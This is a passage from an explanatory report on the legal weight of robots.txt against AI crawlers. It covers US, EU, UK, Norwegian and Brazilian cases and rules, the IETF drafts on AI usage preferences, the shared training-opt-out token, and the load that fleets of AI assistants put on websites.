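Stein's ruling seems right about the wording of section 1201, and it fits RFC 9309's description of robots.txt. But it doesn't settle whether a crawler may ignore the file under other laws, such as trespass law or the CFAA, the anti-hacking law, as law professor Goldman notes in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* Goldman also expects the lawn comparison to help scrapers in those cases.

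### Why a CAPTCHA gets more protection

Reddit has had more success with section 1201 because its case involves a barrier that stops programs. In October 2025 it sued Perplexity and three scraping companies, Oxylabs, AWMProxy and SerpApi. According to Bloomberg Government's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping* (2025), Reddit alleged that the three companies had collected its users' posts from Google's search results and that Perplexity had bought the data from at least one of them. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reports that Perplexity replied that a "daisy chain" of steps separated it from any wrongdoing and that buying scraped data did not break the DMCA.

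Judge Paul Engelmayer, who sits in the same court as Stein, allowed most of the DMCA claims to proceed, in a ruling that MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reported on 31 July. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) summarises his reasoning. Google protects its results pages with SearchGuard, which uses CAPTCHAs and JavaScript tests to turn away automated programs. The defendants argued that SearchGuard couldn't control access, since anyone could read the same pages in a browser. Engelmayer disagreed, and compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens a house only to its residents. He also found it plausible that Perplexity had itself circumvented SearchGuard, because Reddit alleged that Perplexity ran the queries.

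This reasoning could help publishers a good deal, because a news site could leave its articles open to every reader and still argue that a test for bots controls access to them. However, Reddit has yet to prove its allegations. Whoever sets up a barrier also needs the copyright owner's authority. A California court dismissed Google's own DMCA claims against SerpApi because Google hadn't described the terms of its licences, whereas Reddit pointed to specific protections in its agreement with Google. A publisher that owns its articles and tests visitors on its own site should have less trouble showing that authority.

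A server rule that refuses GPTBot by name falls between a Disallow line and a CAPTCHA, and a crawler can get past it by changing its name. Neither judge had to decide whether such a rule controls access. SerpApi's alleged use of false user-agent names was only one part of how its tool got past SearchGuard.

### Contracts, servers and promises

Reddit sued Anthropic in San Francisco in June 2025, making five claims under California law. None of them alleges copyright infringement, as Fortune (2025) points out, and robots.txt plays quite different roles in them.

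| Claim | What Reddit's case rests on | Role of robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The User Agreement's limits on commercial scraping | None needed |
| Trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property) | The burden on Reddit's servers | May help show that the visits were unwelcome |
| Tortious interference | Reddit's privacy commitments to its users | None needed |
| Unjust enrichment | Bypassed safeguards and misrepresented compliance | Part of the alleged misrepresentation |
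| Unfair competition | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | Anthropic allegedly said it obeyed the file while ignoring it |

Robots.txt matters most to the last claim. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), Reddit alleges that Anthropic publicly claimed to honour robots.txt while its crawlers ignored Reddit's directives. On this argument, a company has no general duty to obey the file but may not mislead the public about whether it does. If the argument succeeds, a company that clearly commits to honouring robots.txt will run more risk by ignoring it than one whose documentation says only that its fetcher "may" ignore it, so lawyers could well advise AI companies to promise less.

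A trespass claim depends more on the load a crawler creates than on whether robots.txt disallowed the crawling. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California ordered an auction-comparison site that was crawling eBay about 100,000 times a day to stop. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court made such claims harder to win by requiring actual or threatened harm to the computer system. Slowly reading every disallowed page may therefore not be trespass, but overloading a server might be, even if the owner disallowed nothing.

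Anthropic's main defence so far is that federal copyright law pre-empts Reddit's claims. Copyright law overrides a state-law claim that amounts to a complaint about copying, unless the claim contains some extra element, such as a broken contract. Judges have reached different results when applying this test to scraping. Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim, and Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, notes that earlier rulings on AI training had reached the same result. Engelmayer dismissed Reddit's unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims against SerpApi and Perplexity.

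In the Anthropic case, Judge Trina Thompson found an extra element in all five claims. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved the case to federal court and that Thompson sent it back to state court on 30 March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026) quotes her description of the claims, which included server impairment and "affirmative misrepresentations made by Anthropic". The Ziff Davis and Reddit results can be reconciled, because Ziff Davis complained mainly about the use of its articles, while Reddit complained about how Anthropic accessed its site and what it told people.

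Thompson was deciding which court should hear the case, and Anthropic has since raised the same defence in state court. Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026) reports that Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on 12 August. In *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, Miller (2026) thought Kahn seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy point but saw no sign of how he would rule. No decision appears to be public yet.

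### Can a missing rule count as permission?

AI companies can also use robots.txt in their own defence. The Rio Times' *How Publishers Can Protect Content From AI* reports that OpenAI argued in court papers on 4 September 2026 that website owners give ChatGPT's browsing tool an implied licence to copy their pages unless they opt out. No court seems to have ruled on this argument yet.

Courts in older cases disagreed about whether a publisher who doesn't opt out of copying has permitted it. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a Nevada court found that an author had implicitly allowed Google to show cached copies of his pages because he knew about a tag that would have prevented this and chose not to use it. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a New York court refused to infer a licence for a news-monitoring service from the absence of robots.txt restrictions. The judge thought the company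 doing the copying had to show that it had permission.

Meltwater seems the better guide to today's web. Most websites have no rules for AI crawlers, and many of the artists whom Liu and colleagues surveyed had never heard of robots.txt. It's hard to infer consent from people who didn't know they could refuse. OpenAI's argument is also hard to reconcile with its own documentation, where it tells owners that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User. Owners need a working way to opt out before anyone can treat their failure to use it as permission.

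A record of refusing crawlers might also help a publisher argue against fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider whether the copying harms the market for the work, and a publisher that refuses free access and sells licences can argue that a market for those licences exists. The Rio Times reports that on 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court counted harm to the market for AI training licences against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had copied legal summaries from Thomson Reuters. A California court had rejected a similar argument from authors in a suit against Meta, so this benefit is far from certain.

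### The European reservation right

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large amounts of material. Copyright owners can withdraw this permission by reserving their rights. For online works, they must do so in an appropriate way, "such as machine-readable means". A reservation doesn't stop research organisations or cultural heritage institutions from mining works for scientific research, because a separate exception covers that.

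The directive doesn't mention robots.txt, and its recitals give a website's terms and conditions as another way to make a reservation. A German case raised the question of whether terms written for people are machine-readable. It concerned LAION, a non-profit that published a dataset of nearly six billion image links with descriptions. In 2021 LAION downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website to check whether it matched its description. The agency's terms, written in ordinary English, forbade automated programs.

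Hamburg's regional court ruled for LAION in September 2024 because LAION was doing research, but suggested in passing that modern AI might make plain language machine-readable. An appeals court upheld the result in December 2025 but was stricter about the plain-language reservation of rights. It judged the agency's terms by the technology of 2021, and Kneschke had not shown that programs could reliably interpret such terms at that time. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. A plain-language reservation might fare better against a company that copied the page in 2026, when its own models could read the terms, but a copyright owner can avoid the argument by using robots.txt.

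Even a robots.txt file may reserve fewer rights than its publisher expects. In October 2024 an Amsterdam court heard a case that DPG Media and other publishers had brought against HowardsHome, a news-monitoring service. The publishers' files blocked particular AI bots by name, and the court did not accept this as a reservation of rights against HowardsHome. A publisher with an allowlist would be in a better position, since the "*" group in its file blocks every crawler the file doesn't name.

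The EU's AI Act also requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. The Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet this requirement. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit to using crawlers that "read and follow" robots.txt as RFC 9309 specifies, and to respecting other suitable machine-readable reservations. The commitment also covers crawlers that other companies run on a signatory's behalf. The Code encourages companies with search engines to make sure that refusing AI training doesn't harm a site's place in search results.

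Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the Code's first signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign at all. Signing is voluntary, but companies that didn't sign are still bound by the duty in the AI Act and have to show the Commission another way of meeting it. Google cites the Code in explaining its support for a shared training signal. Search Engine Roundtable quotes Google as saying that the Code treats robots.txt as a primary way for publishers to state machine-readable preferences.

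Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from these companies, require them to fix violations, and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

These powers won't do much for an individual publisher. Under the Act's recitals, the Commission checks whether a company has a proper policy and doesn't investigate what happened to each work. A publisher that wants compensation for copied articles still has to sue under national copyright law and prove that the company copied them. The Code's robots.txt commitment concerns crawling for training, so it doesn't settle whether ChatGPT-User or Google-Agent has to obey the file when a user asks a question.

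### An opt-out made for Google

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) could act against Google without deciding what robots.txt means in law. Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action* explains that the CMA can set conduct rules for a company once it has designated the company as having strategic market status. Only companies with a turnover above £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide are eligible, and the CMA must find that they have "substantial, entrenched market power". The CMA designated Google in general search in October 2025, which allowed it to require Google in June 2026 to let publishers opt out of its AI search features.

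Google put the resulting control in Search Console because a Disallow rule for Googlebot would also have affected ordinary search. A regulator backs the requests that site owners make through this setting, and a company that breaks a conduct requirement can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. But the requirement binds only Google, so it doesn't help publishers stay out of another company's AI answers. The approach works best when one company is so large that websites can't realistically block it, which is also when robots.txt is least useful.

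### Meta's terms for business accounts

In October 2026, Meta showed businesses new terms that would have let it crawl websites associated with accounts on Facebook, Instagram and its other services. *Meta's New Terms Expand Crawling Rights Beyond Advertisers* (Southern, 2026) notes that advertisers had already granted Meta some of these rights. The new terms would have extended them to any business with a Facebook page, and the first version listed "train" among Meta's permitted uses of the content.

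A business would have accepted the terms by continuing to use its account. In *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (2026), the News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,000 American publishers, complained that publishers could refuse only by giving up Meta's business products and the audience that came with them. The terms also let Meta create "test credentials", which the group feared Meta would use to get past registration walls.

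Suppose a newspaper has a Facebook page and disallows Meta-ExternalAgent, Meta's training crawler, in robots.txt. Under the new terms, the newspaper would have privately authorised Meta to crawl despite this public refusal. If Meta had then ignored the file, it could have cited the contract in its defence. The contract would have been much easier to enforce than the refusal. The law professor Benjamin Sobel explains in Search Engine Journal's *Meta Drops Training From Its Crawl Clause And Keeps The Crawl* that robots.txt gives a site no enforceable right.

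Meta denied that it planned to override anyone's refusal. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the terms gave it no new rights to supersede preferences in robots.txt, according to Engadget's *Meta tweaks its new terms of service after backlash against scraping*. On 16 October Meta removed the word "train" and limited the crawling to advertising and business products. But the revised clause still didn't mention robots.txt, and Matt Topic, a media lawyer, thought the remaining word "develop" was broad enough to include training. Even if Stone described Meta's intentions accurately, a publisher would still have been relying on a spokesman's statement to limit a contract it had accepted.

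On 28 October, the Oslo District Court temporarily barred Meta from applying the terms, at the request of ten Norwegian media groups. MBL, the trade body that backed the groups, says the court agreed that Meta had a dominant position and that the terms were unreasonable, according to The Rio Times' *Norway's Meta Order and What It Covers*. The order lasts until a court makes a final ruling on whether the terms are lawful. Dagens PS's *Norsk domstol stoppar Meta* quotes the court's concern that publishers risked losing control of editorial content they had built up over many years.

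The Norwegian groups also wanted the contract to require Meta to respect reservations such as robots.txt. That would have reversed the effect of Meta's clause. A publisher could then have sued for breach of contract if Meta ignored its robots.txt file, without having to show that the file was binding on its own.

On 3 November a São Paulo court also issued a provisional order, according to three Brazilian associations of newspapers, magazines and broadcasters cited by the Rio Times. They say it bars Meta from collecting or using their members' content without authorisation, including for AI training, and requires Meta to keep the members' accounts open without penalty. Without that protection, publishers could have lost their accounts by refusing to let Meta use their content. The fine is R$1 million (about US$182,000) a day, up to R$100 million. That is a small sum for Meta, though ignoring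 a court order would have other consequences.

The CMA opened its own investigation on 30 October into whether Meta's commercial terms breached competition law, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta Paused Its New Business Terms*. Tameez's *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (2026) reported on 5 November that Meta had delayed the changes indefinitely. Meta says in *Our Approach to Updating Our Commercial Terms of Service* (2026) that it follows robots.txt as its crawler documentation describes, and that it expects to discuss revised terms with publishers and regulators in early 2027. Prensa SC's *Meta pausó sus términos para rastrear sitios de empresas* found no reports in November that the courts had lifted their orders or the CMA had closed its investigation.

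The pause doesn't affect the permission advertisers have already given. Search Engine Journal's *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* reports that advertising terms dated August 2025 let Meta crawl the domains of anyone who places an ad order, for purposes including "research and training". Those terms don't mention robots.txt either. A publisher that advertises its subscriptions on Facebook may therefore have permitted crawling that its robots.txt file appears to disallow.

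### When a request becomes a duty

A crawler operator has a duty to obey a Disallow line only when a law, a contract or a public commitment creates one, so the same line can have different legal weight for different operators.

| Who ignores the Disallow line | Legal weight of the line |
|---|---|
| A company training AI, under section 1201 in the US | A request, on Stein's reading |
| A company that publicly promised to obey robots.txt, in California | Possible evidence of a misleading business practice, still undecided |
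| A company mining works commercially in the EU | A reservation of rights, if the rule covers its crawler |
| A research organisation mining works for science in the EU | No power to forbid the copying |
| A company with a contract that permits the crawling | Possibly overridden by the contract |

A legal duty also needs someone able to enforce it. A publisher in Germany may have a valid reservation against a crawler that poses as Chrome, but it can't sue until it finds out who sent the crawler. The Commission can demand records from an AI company it already suspects, which a small publisher usually can't do. Among the parties described here, the Commission is best placed to check whether companies that promised to read robots.txt actually do.

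## How is a common rule for AI training being written?

A website owner who wants to refuse AI training has to name each company's crawler in robots.txt. Even then, the owner can only ask those crawlers not to fetch pages, and can't use the file to specify what a company may do with a page once it has a copy. The IETF's AI Preferences working group, AIPREF, has been trying since 2025 to agree on a vocabulary for these preferences. On 30 October 2026, with that work unfinished, an Anthropic engineer proposed a shortcut that covers only training. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would support it.

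### Separating fetching from use

Nottingham and Krishnan call the underlying difficulty "crawl time vs. inference time". A site can state its wishes only when a crawler visits, but the company that later trains a model on the page, or uses it to answer a question, may not be the one that sent the crawler. AIPREF therefore wants the preference to apply to how the page is used, no matter who fetched it. It has split the work into two drafts, one that defines the uses and one that describes how to attach a preference to a page.

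Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define three categories:

| Category | Label | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Training | train-ai | Using a page to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model |
| AI Use | ai-use | Giving a page to a generative model as input, unless the user provided it directly |
| Search | search | Using a page in a service that mainly selects pages and directs people to them |

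Learned parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The AI Training category excludes models that only classify, rank or score things. The Search category requires a link to the original page and does not cover AI-written summaries. It lets a search engine train models for its own ranking, even if a site refuses AI Training, because Search overrides the other two categories.

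A company that reads a site's preferences gets one of three answers for each category: allowed, disallowed or unknown. If two statements conflict, the refusal applies. The answer is unknown if the owner stated no preference or wrote one incorrectly. For example, a capital letter in a label makes every preference on that line unknown. Keller and Thomson take no position on how a company should treat an unknown preference.

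Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, propose a Content-Usage line for robots.txt and a header of the same name that a server can send with a page. An owner might write this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /account/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /press-kit/ train-ai=y

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /account/
```

Most crawlers would read the first group. They may fetch /news/today.html, but the owner asks their operators not to train on it. The owner accepts training on the press kit, because the rule with the longer path applies. The account pages have no usage preference, since the draft attaches preferences only to pages that a crawler may fetch. A fetcher that ignores the Disallow line and takes an account page would find nothing in the file against training on that page. The owner could cover this case by stating the preference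 in the header, which arrives with the page.

ExampleBot reads only its own group, which has no Content-Usage line, so its operator would treat the owner's wishes on training as unknown. A site with separate groups for 20 crawlers would have to repeat the line in each group. The line lets owners state their wishes on use separately from their rules on fetching, but they still have to keep track of crawler names.

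### Why the categories were hard to agree on

In mid-2025, the IETF published a version of the vocabulary with five categories: text and data mining, AI training, generative AI training, search, and AI inference (running a trained model). Much of the early argument was about how broad the top category should be. The notes in the IETF's *London 2025.07.17-18* (2025) record one participant's worry that sites refusing all automated processing would also exclude non-commercial uses "that are probably good". Another wanted an all-encompassing category because it would not depend on differences between national laws. A third objected that a category as broad as "all" would do the same job as the original robots.txt.

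A version reproduced by Open Future (2026), the think tank where Keller works, kept a top category called automated processing, which contained all the others. The group then held a last call, a final round of comments, which ended on 18 September 2025 (Nottingham, *WG Last Call*, 2025) but did not produce agreement. Five more versions followed, and the latest has dropped the top category but still carries a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus. In February 2026, Nottingham's *Application Directives in robots.txt* (2026), a draft with the file name "plan-b", offered an alternative in which sites would address their preferences to specific applications.

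The AI Use category has brought the dispute over user-triggered fetchers into the working group. The category doesn't apply if a user pastes the text of an article into a chatbot, because the user has provided it directly. Keller and Thomson leave open whether it applies if the user pastes only the address. Nate Hake started a discussion of three such scenarios on the group's mailing list (IETF, 2026) in August. In October he began another thread by asking why the group was protecting "non-consensual AI 'user' usage".

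Kahle, of the Internet Archive, had asked the group not to add AI features to robots.txt because he feared that files that don't reflect their owners' wishes would become legally binding. European law already gives some of these files legal force, so the risk he described doesn't depend on AIPREF. A line specifically about training would at least be better evidence of an owner's wishes than an old Disallow rule.

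Neither draft is a standard. The vocabulary's ninth version came out on 14 September 2026 and expires on 18 March 2027 unless the group renews it. The sixth version of the Content-Usage draft dates from 19 August and expires on 20 February. Its previous version was due to expire on 1 May, more than three months before the sixth appeared. According to Search Engine Journal, the group had put the Content-Usage draft aside to make progress on the vocabulary.

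### Kelley's shared token

Kevin Kelley, Anthropic's technical lead for standards, borrowed the one definition that his proposal needed and left the other two categories to the working group. His draft, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, adds no new kind of line to robots.txt. An owner writes an ordinary group under a name that no crawler uses, as in Kelley's example:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
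Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

Kelley calls the name a policy token. It resembles a control token such as Google-Extended but doesn't belong to one company. According to specification.website, Disallow under this name expresses a preference against generative AI training on the listed paths, and Allow a preference for it. The site owner in the example therefore refuses training on everything on the site except the press kit. Every participating company reads the same group, so the owner doesn't have to repeat it for each crawler.

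A "*" group never matches the token, although a program without its own group usually falls back on "*". The exception makes sense because people wrote their "*" groups to control crawling. An owner who disallowed /search/ in 2010 to keep robots out of endless result pages expressed no view on AI training, but with the fallback, every page outside /search/ would look as if the owner had left it open to training. The drawback is that an allowlist ending with "Disallow: /" for all other crawlers does not count as a training refusal under Kelley's draft, so the publisher has to add the new group as well.

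If a file has no group for the token, the owner has expressed no preference. Kelley points out that this is true of every robots.txt file published before his draft. His draft treats a missing group as neither consent nor refusal.

The token also doesn't control crawling. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* quotes the draft's statement that it "is not a directive for crawling behavior". A crawler that collects pages only for training may skip those it can't use, but the draft doesn't require it to.

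### One file and three programs

Suppose a news site had only the first of these groups and now adds the second:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /account/

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The new group doesn't change which pages any program may fetch. It changes what the owner has asked companies to do with them.

| Program | Page | May it fetch the page? | What the new group adds |
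|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot, a training crawler | /news/today.html | Yes | A refusal of training, so the crawler may skip the page |
| ClaudeBot | /press-kit/launch.html | Yes | Permission to train on the page |
| OAI-SearchBot, a search crawler | /news/today.html | Yes | A refusal of training on the copy, with no effect on search |
| Claude-User, an assistant's fetcher | /news/today.html | Yes | A refusal of training on the copy, with no effect on the answer |

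A rule about use has an advantage in the case of the search crawler. OpenAI may use one crawl for both search and training, and the token lets a site owner accept the visit but refuse one of those uses.

The owner may notice no difference in the training crawler's visits. ClaudeBot could keep fetching the front page every hour while Anthropic left the page out of the training data, so an owner who wants to save bandwidth still has to disallow ClaudeBot by name. The server log also can't show whether a company kept its promise, because it records downloads but not how the company uses them.

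Very little changes for the assistant, because reading a page to answer a question counts as AI Use, which the token doesn't cover. Under the draft's definition, the refusal would still apply if the company later trained a generative model on the stored page.

### How four companies plan to apply it

The companies that announced support agree on the three lines but disagree about their effects. They disagree most about grounding, which means supplying pages to a model as it answers.

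| Company | Date for support | What a training refusal does to grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Development has begun, no completion date | No effect announced |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" from October 2026 | No effect announced |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | None, because grounding has its own setting |
| Google | Early 2027 | Also refuses grounding in Gemini Apps and on Vertex AI, unless the site specifies Google-Extended |

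Google's John Mueller said, in a post quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, that if a site uses the token to opt out and doesn't mention Google-Extended, Google will act "as if the publisher had disallowed Google-Extended". Google-Extended covers both training and grounding, so an owner who only meant to refuse training could also lose links in Gemini's answers. Allowing Google-Extended makes the site eligible for those links again, but appears to permit Gemini training too. Search Engine Journal found no way in Google's documentation to allow one and refuse the other.

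Microsoft will read the shared token for training and is adding a separate grounding preference that owners set page by page. Grounding is allowed by default, and owners can refuse it with "Disallow". A third value, "DisallowExtended", lets Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot, use the page but keeps it out of the grounding service that Microsoft sells to other businesses. Microsoft warns that either restriction will make a site less visible in AI answers, though not in ordinary Bing results. Owners can also set the training preference for a single page, which overrides robots.txt there.

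Microsoft currently lets sites limit training and grounding with two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, but will stop reading them for this purpose after 1 March 2027. According to Search Engine Journal, Microsoft will also ignore the old tags across a whole site once it finds any of the new settings there. If so, an owner who adds Kelley's three lines and changes nothing else would refuse training but unintentionally lose an existing limit on grounding, because the new grounding setting defaults to "allow". Google, OpenAI and Kelley say their companies' existing controls will keep working.

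OpenAI has not explained what it will do if a site's shared rule and the site's GPTBot rule conflict. It promises to honour the signal for "foundational generative AI training", which TechRadar thinks sounds narrower than the draft. The draft covers any change to a generative model's learned parameters, which would include fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a particular task), but it is unclear whether OpenAI considers fine-tuning "foundational".

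Meta has praised the idea without promising to adopt it. Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?* quotes Meta spokesman Andy Stone, who called a common signal "an important step" and said the company looked forward to working on the standards with other AI companies. He gave no date. Like OpenAI, he referred to "foundational" training.

Press reports disagree about whether Anthropic already supports the token. The Indian Express' *How a new standard could make it easier for publishers* reports that Anthropic has adopted it, while Digiday reports that adoption is still rolling out. Kelley's own message to the working group, which is better evidence, said that Anthropic had started development and that covering all its services would take some time. On the day he posted it, Anthropic's help page for site owners still listed only its three named crawlers. Some of Anthropic's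 services may already read the token, but site owners can't yet rely on all of them to do so.

The reports also conflict on whether the token stops crawlers. Engadget's *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls* says the token will block crawlers that gather training data, and The Indian Express says the four companies will keep their AI crawlers off sites that use it. Kelley's draft contradicts both, as does Microsoft's post, which says its settings "govern use of content, not crawl access". The confusion may have arisen because the draft permits training crawlers to skip pages, or because the word "Disallow" has meant "do not fetch" since 1994.

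### Content Signals and other formats

Cloudflare had already introduced its own usage preferences, the Content Signals Policy. Its three signals are search, ai-input and ai-train. An owner can set each to yes or no, and leaving one out expresses no preference. For example, Cloudflare suggests that an owner can put "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no" in the "*" group. The policy also adds an explanation for human readers to robots.txt, including a reminder that the signals may have legal effect in some countries.

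Content Signals covers more than Kelley's token because ai-input lets site owners refuse to have their pages used in AI answers. But the large AI companies have made no comparable joint commitment to it. Its supporters submitted it to the IETF working group as an individual draft, *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025), which was due to expire in April 2026.

Other proposals add conditions or put the preferences elsewhere. Canel and Madhavan (2025) suggested an earlier extension to robots.txt in *Robots Exclusion Protocol Extension to communicate AI preferences vocabulary*. Cardillo (2026) proposes a separate file, ai.txt, with training, licensing and audit terms. Shivam, in *AI training opt out*, also describes TDMRep, a protocol for reserving text and data mining rights, and a press standards body's recommendation that publishers embed copyright information in images and videos. Embedded information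 stays with an image when someone copies it to another site, unless they remove it.

Having more formats makes it more likely that a site owner will write a preference that crawlers don't recognise. Creative Commons, which publishes standard copyright licences, has proposed adding exceptions to the Content-Usage line. *Preference Signals for AI Data Use* gives an example that refuses generative AI training unless the developer gives credit and meets a further condition. The example uses the label "train-genai" from an earlier draft. The label is now "train-ai", and software that follows the current vocabulary ignores labels it doesn't know, so a site that copied the old example would express no training preference.

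### Objections to the shared token

Alex Springer, technical lead at the publishers' coalition SPUR, told Digiday that the token could make permission the default. He thinks companies should need an owner's direct consent to train on a page, and that an industry-wide opt-out makes the opposite look normal. His concern is reasonable, because an easier opt-out makes it easier for companies to present an owner's silence as a choice. In 2024 Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, described open-web content as "freeware" for training, with an exception for sites that explicitly object. OpenAI has argued in court that owners who don't opt out of ChatGPT's browsing tool have given the company an implied licence.

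Kelley's draft defines silence as no preference, so it doesn't support that argument. A publisher could quote this definition against any company that claimed an implied licence. The token also didn't introduce opt-outs to the EU, where copyright law already relied on them. But the definition doesn't stop anyone from training on a site that states no preference. Springer's objection applies mainly to what companies do when a preference is unknown, and neither Kelley nor the working group has proposed a rule for that.

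The token also doesn't apply to pages that companies have already collected. Under the Content-Usage draft, a preference applies only after a crawler has read the new robots.txt and fetched the page again. Suppose a crawler copies an article on 1 March, the owner refuses training on 2 March, and the crawler returns on 1 June. The refusal covers the June copy but not the March one, even if the company hasn't yet trained on either. Removing an article's influence from a finished model would be hard, but checking stored pages against each site's current robots.txt before the next training run would be much easier. None of the companies' announcements, as reported, promises such a check.

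A company can also get the same pages from somebody else. Paul Bannister of Raptive told Digiday that none of the four has ruled out buying data from scrapers that ignore the token, or using open collections such as Common Crawl. He called the token "window dressing". A rule about use ought to cover bought copies too, but only if the buyer checks the preferences of the site each page came from.

Digiday supports its doubts about compliance with data from ScalePost, a company that measures visibility in AI products. Over 30 days, crawlers from the four companies made about 1 billion requests to more than 50 publisher properties, and only 0.15% of the requests were for robots.txt. Digiday concludes that crawlers rarely check the file, but the percentage doesn't show this, because it amounts to 1.5 million requests for robots.txt, or an average of up to 1,000 a day for each property. The standard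 lets a crawler use one copy for 24 hours. Some crawlers may still never check, so figures for each crawler would be more useful.

Springer also objects to the procedure. He said that the IETF exists so that people can work out standards in public, but that the companies instead announced their support for an unreviewed draft, using their "collective weight" to impose it. Kelley submitted the draft as an individual, the IETF has not endorsed it, and it expires on 3 May 2027 unless he revises it. Google replies that the proposal uses the working group's definition of training, reflects requests from publishers, civil society groups and regulators, and gives owners a control sooner, while discussion of the other categories continues. Kelley plans to bring his design back to the group as a change to the Content-Usage draft.

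The companies have a fair point about speed, because the group still had no agreed vocabulary more than a year after its last call. But an announcement by four large companies puts pressure on the group, because thousands of sites may add the token to their files before it decides. If the group then chose a different name or meaning, those files would be out of date.

The companies also chose the part of the vocabulary that requires them to give up the least. They already offered ways to refuse training, and the token makes those refusals easier to express. The token doesn't cover AI Use, which Digiday describes as central to most recent licensing deals between publishers and technology companies. A rule about training gives no new bargaining power to a publisher that wants payment when a chatbot draws on today's news.

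The token could still help owners who don't have time to follow each company's documentation. Three lines would cover all participating companies, including any training crawlers they launch later under new names. Even Bannister, who called the token useless, compared it to a front-door lock, which is worth having because it keeps some thieves out.

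## How should an agent behave where no rule covers its requests?

Robots.txt and the proposals to extend it help an AI agent only if a site's owner has written something that applies to the visit, and often the owner hasn't. A sensible default is then to behave as one would want every similar agent to behave, because a company that runs one assistant usually runs many copies of it. This requires very little of an agent that opens a single page, but much more when 100,000 assistants request the same page at around the same time. At that scale, the company that runs the assistants makes most of the useful decisions, not the AI model.

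Four invented visits show where the rules run out:

- A user asks when a village museum opens. The museum's site has no robots.txt file, so RFC 9309 lets a crawler fetch anything, but the owner may never have heard of the file.
- A user is tracing a great-grandmother through a local history archive. In 2010 the archive disallowed /search/ for all robots, and nobody has edited the file since.
- A user wants a tennis court. The club's booking page is open to anyone and doesn't mention software, and the assistant could watch it all day for a cancellation.
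- A user wants to know how often a council refuses loft conversions. The answer lies in 6,000 decisions, each on its own page of the council's website.

### Why good manners in one agent are not enough

Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people each ask an assistant for a daily digest, and that every digest draws on the same 20 pages of one news site. Each assistant makes only 20 requests a day, but together they make 2 million. If the requests arrived evenly, the site would receive about 23 a second. If all the assistants ran between 7:00 and 7:10, because people want the news at breakfast, it would receive about 3,300 a second during those ten minutes.

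During those ten minutes, each assistant opens one page every 30 seconds, which Koster described in 1996 as accepted practice. At the one page a minute he had suggested in 1993, the assistants would need 20 minutes and the site would still receive about 1,700 requests a second, so a speed limit on each agent protects a site only while there are few agents.

The company that runs the assistants can reduce the load by spreading the visits out, or by fetching each page once and sharing the copy among its users.

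| Arrangement | Requests a day | Rate while the assistants run |
|---|---|---|
| Separate visits, all within ten minutes | 2,000,000 | About 3,300 a second |
| Separate visits, spread over two hours | 2,000,000 | About 280 a second |
| Separate visits, spread over the whole day | 2,000,000 | About 23 a second |
| Shared copies, renewed every ten minutes all day | 2,880 | One every 30 seconds |
| Shared copies, fetched once each morning over ten minutes | 20 | One every 30 seconds |

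Spreading out the visits lowers peak traffic but not the total. If an average page is 100 kilobytes, the site still sends 200 gigabytes a day. With shared copies renewed every ten minutes, it sends 288 megabytes. Even if five companies each kept their own copies, the site would handle less than 1% of the original requests.

Sharing a stored copy doesn't work for pages that differ from reader to reader, such as an account page, and the copy can be out of date. The publisher also can't tell from 2,880 requests in its log that 100,000 people received a digest.

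Products of this kind are already on sale. Releasebot's *OpenAI Release Notes*, a collection of the company's announcements, reports that OpenAI began rolling out its "proactive personal assistants called dots" worldwide on 2 December 2026. David Buttle set up a digest of this kind, a daily briefing, when he tested Dots.

### Two drafts for crawler operators

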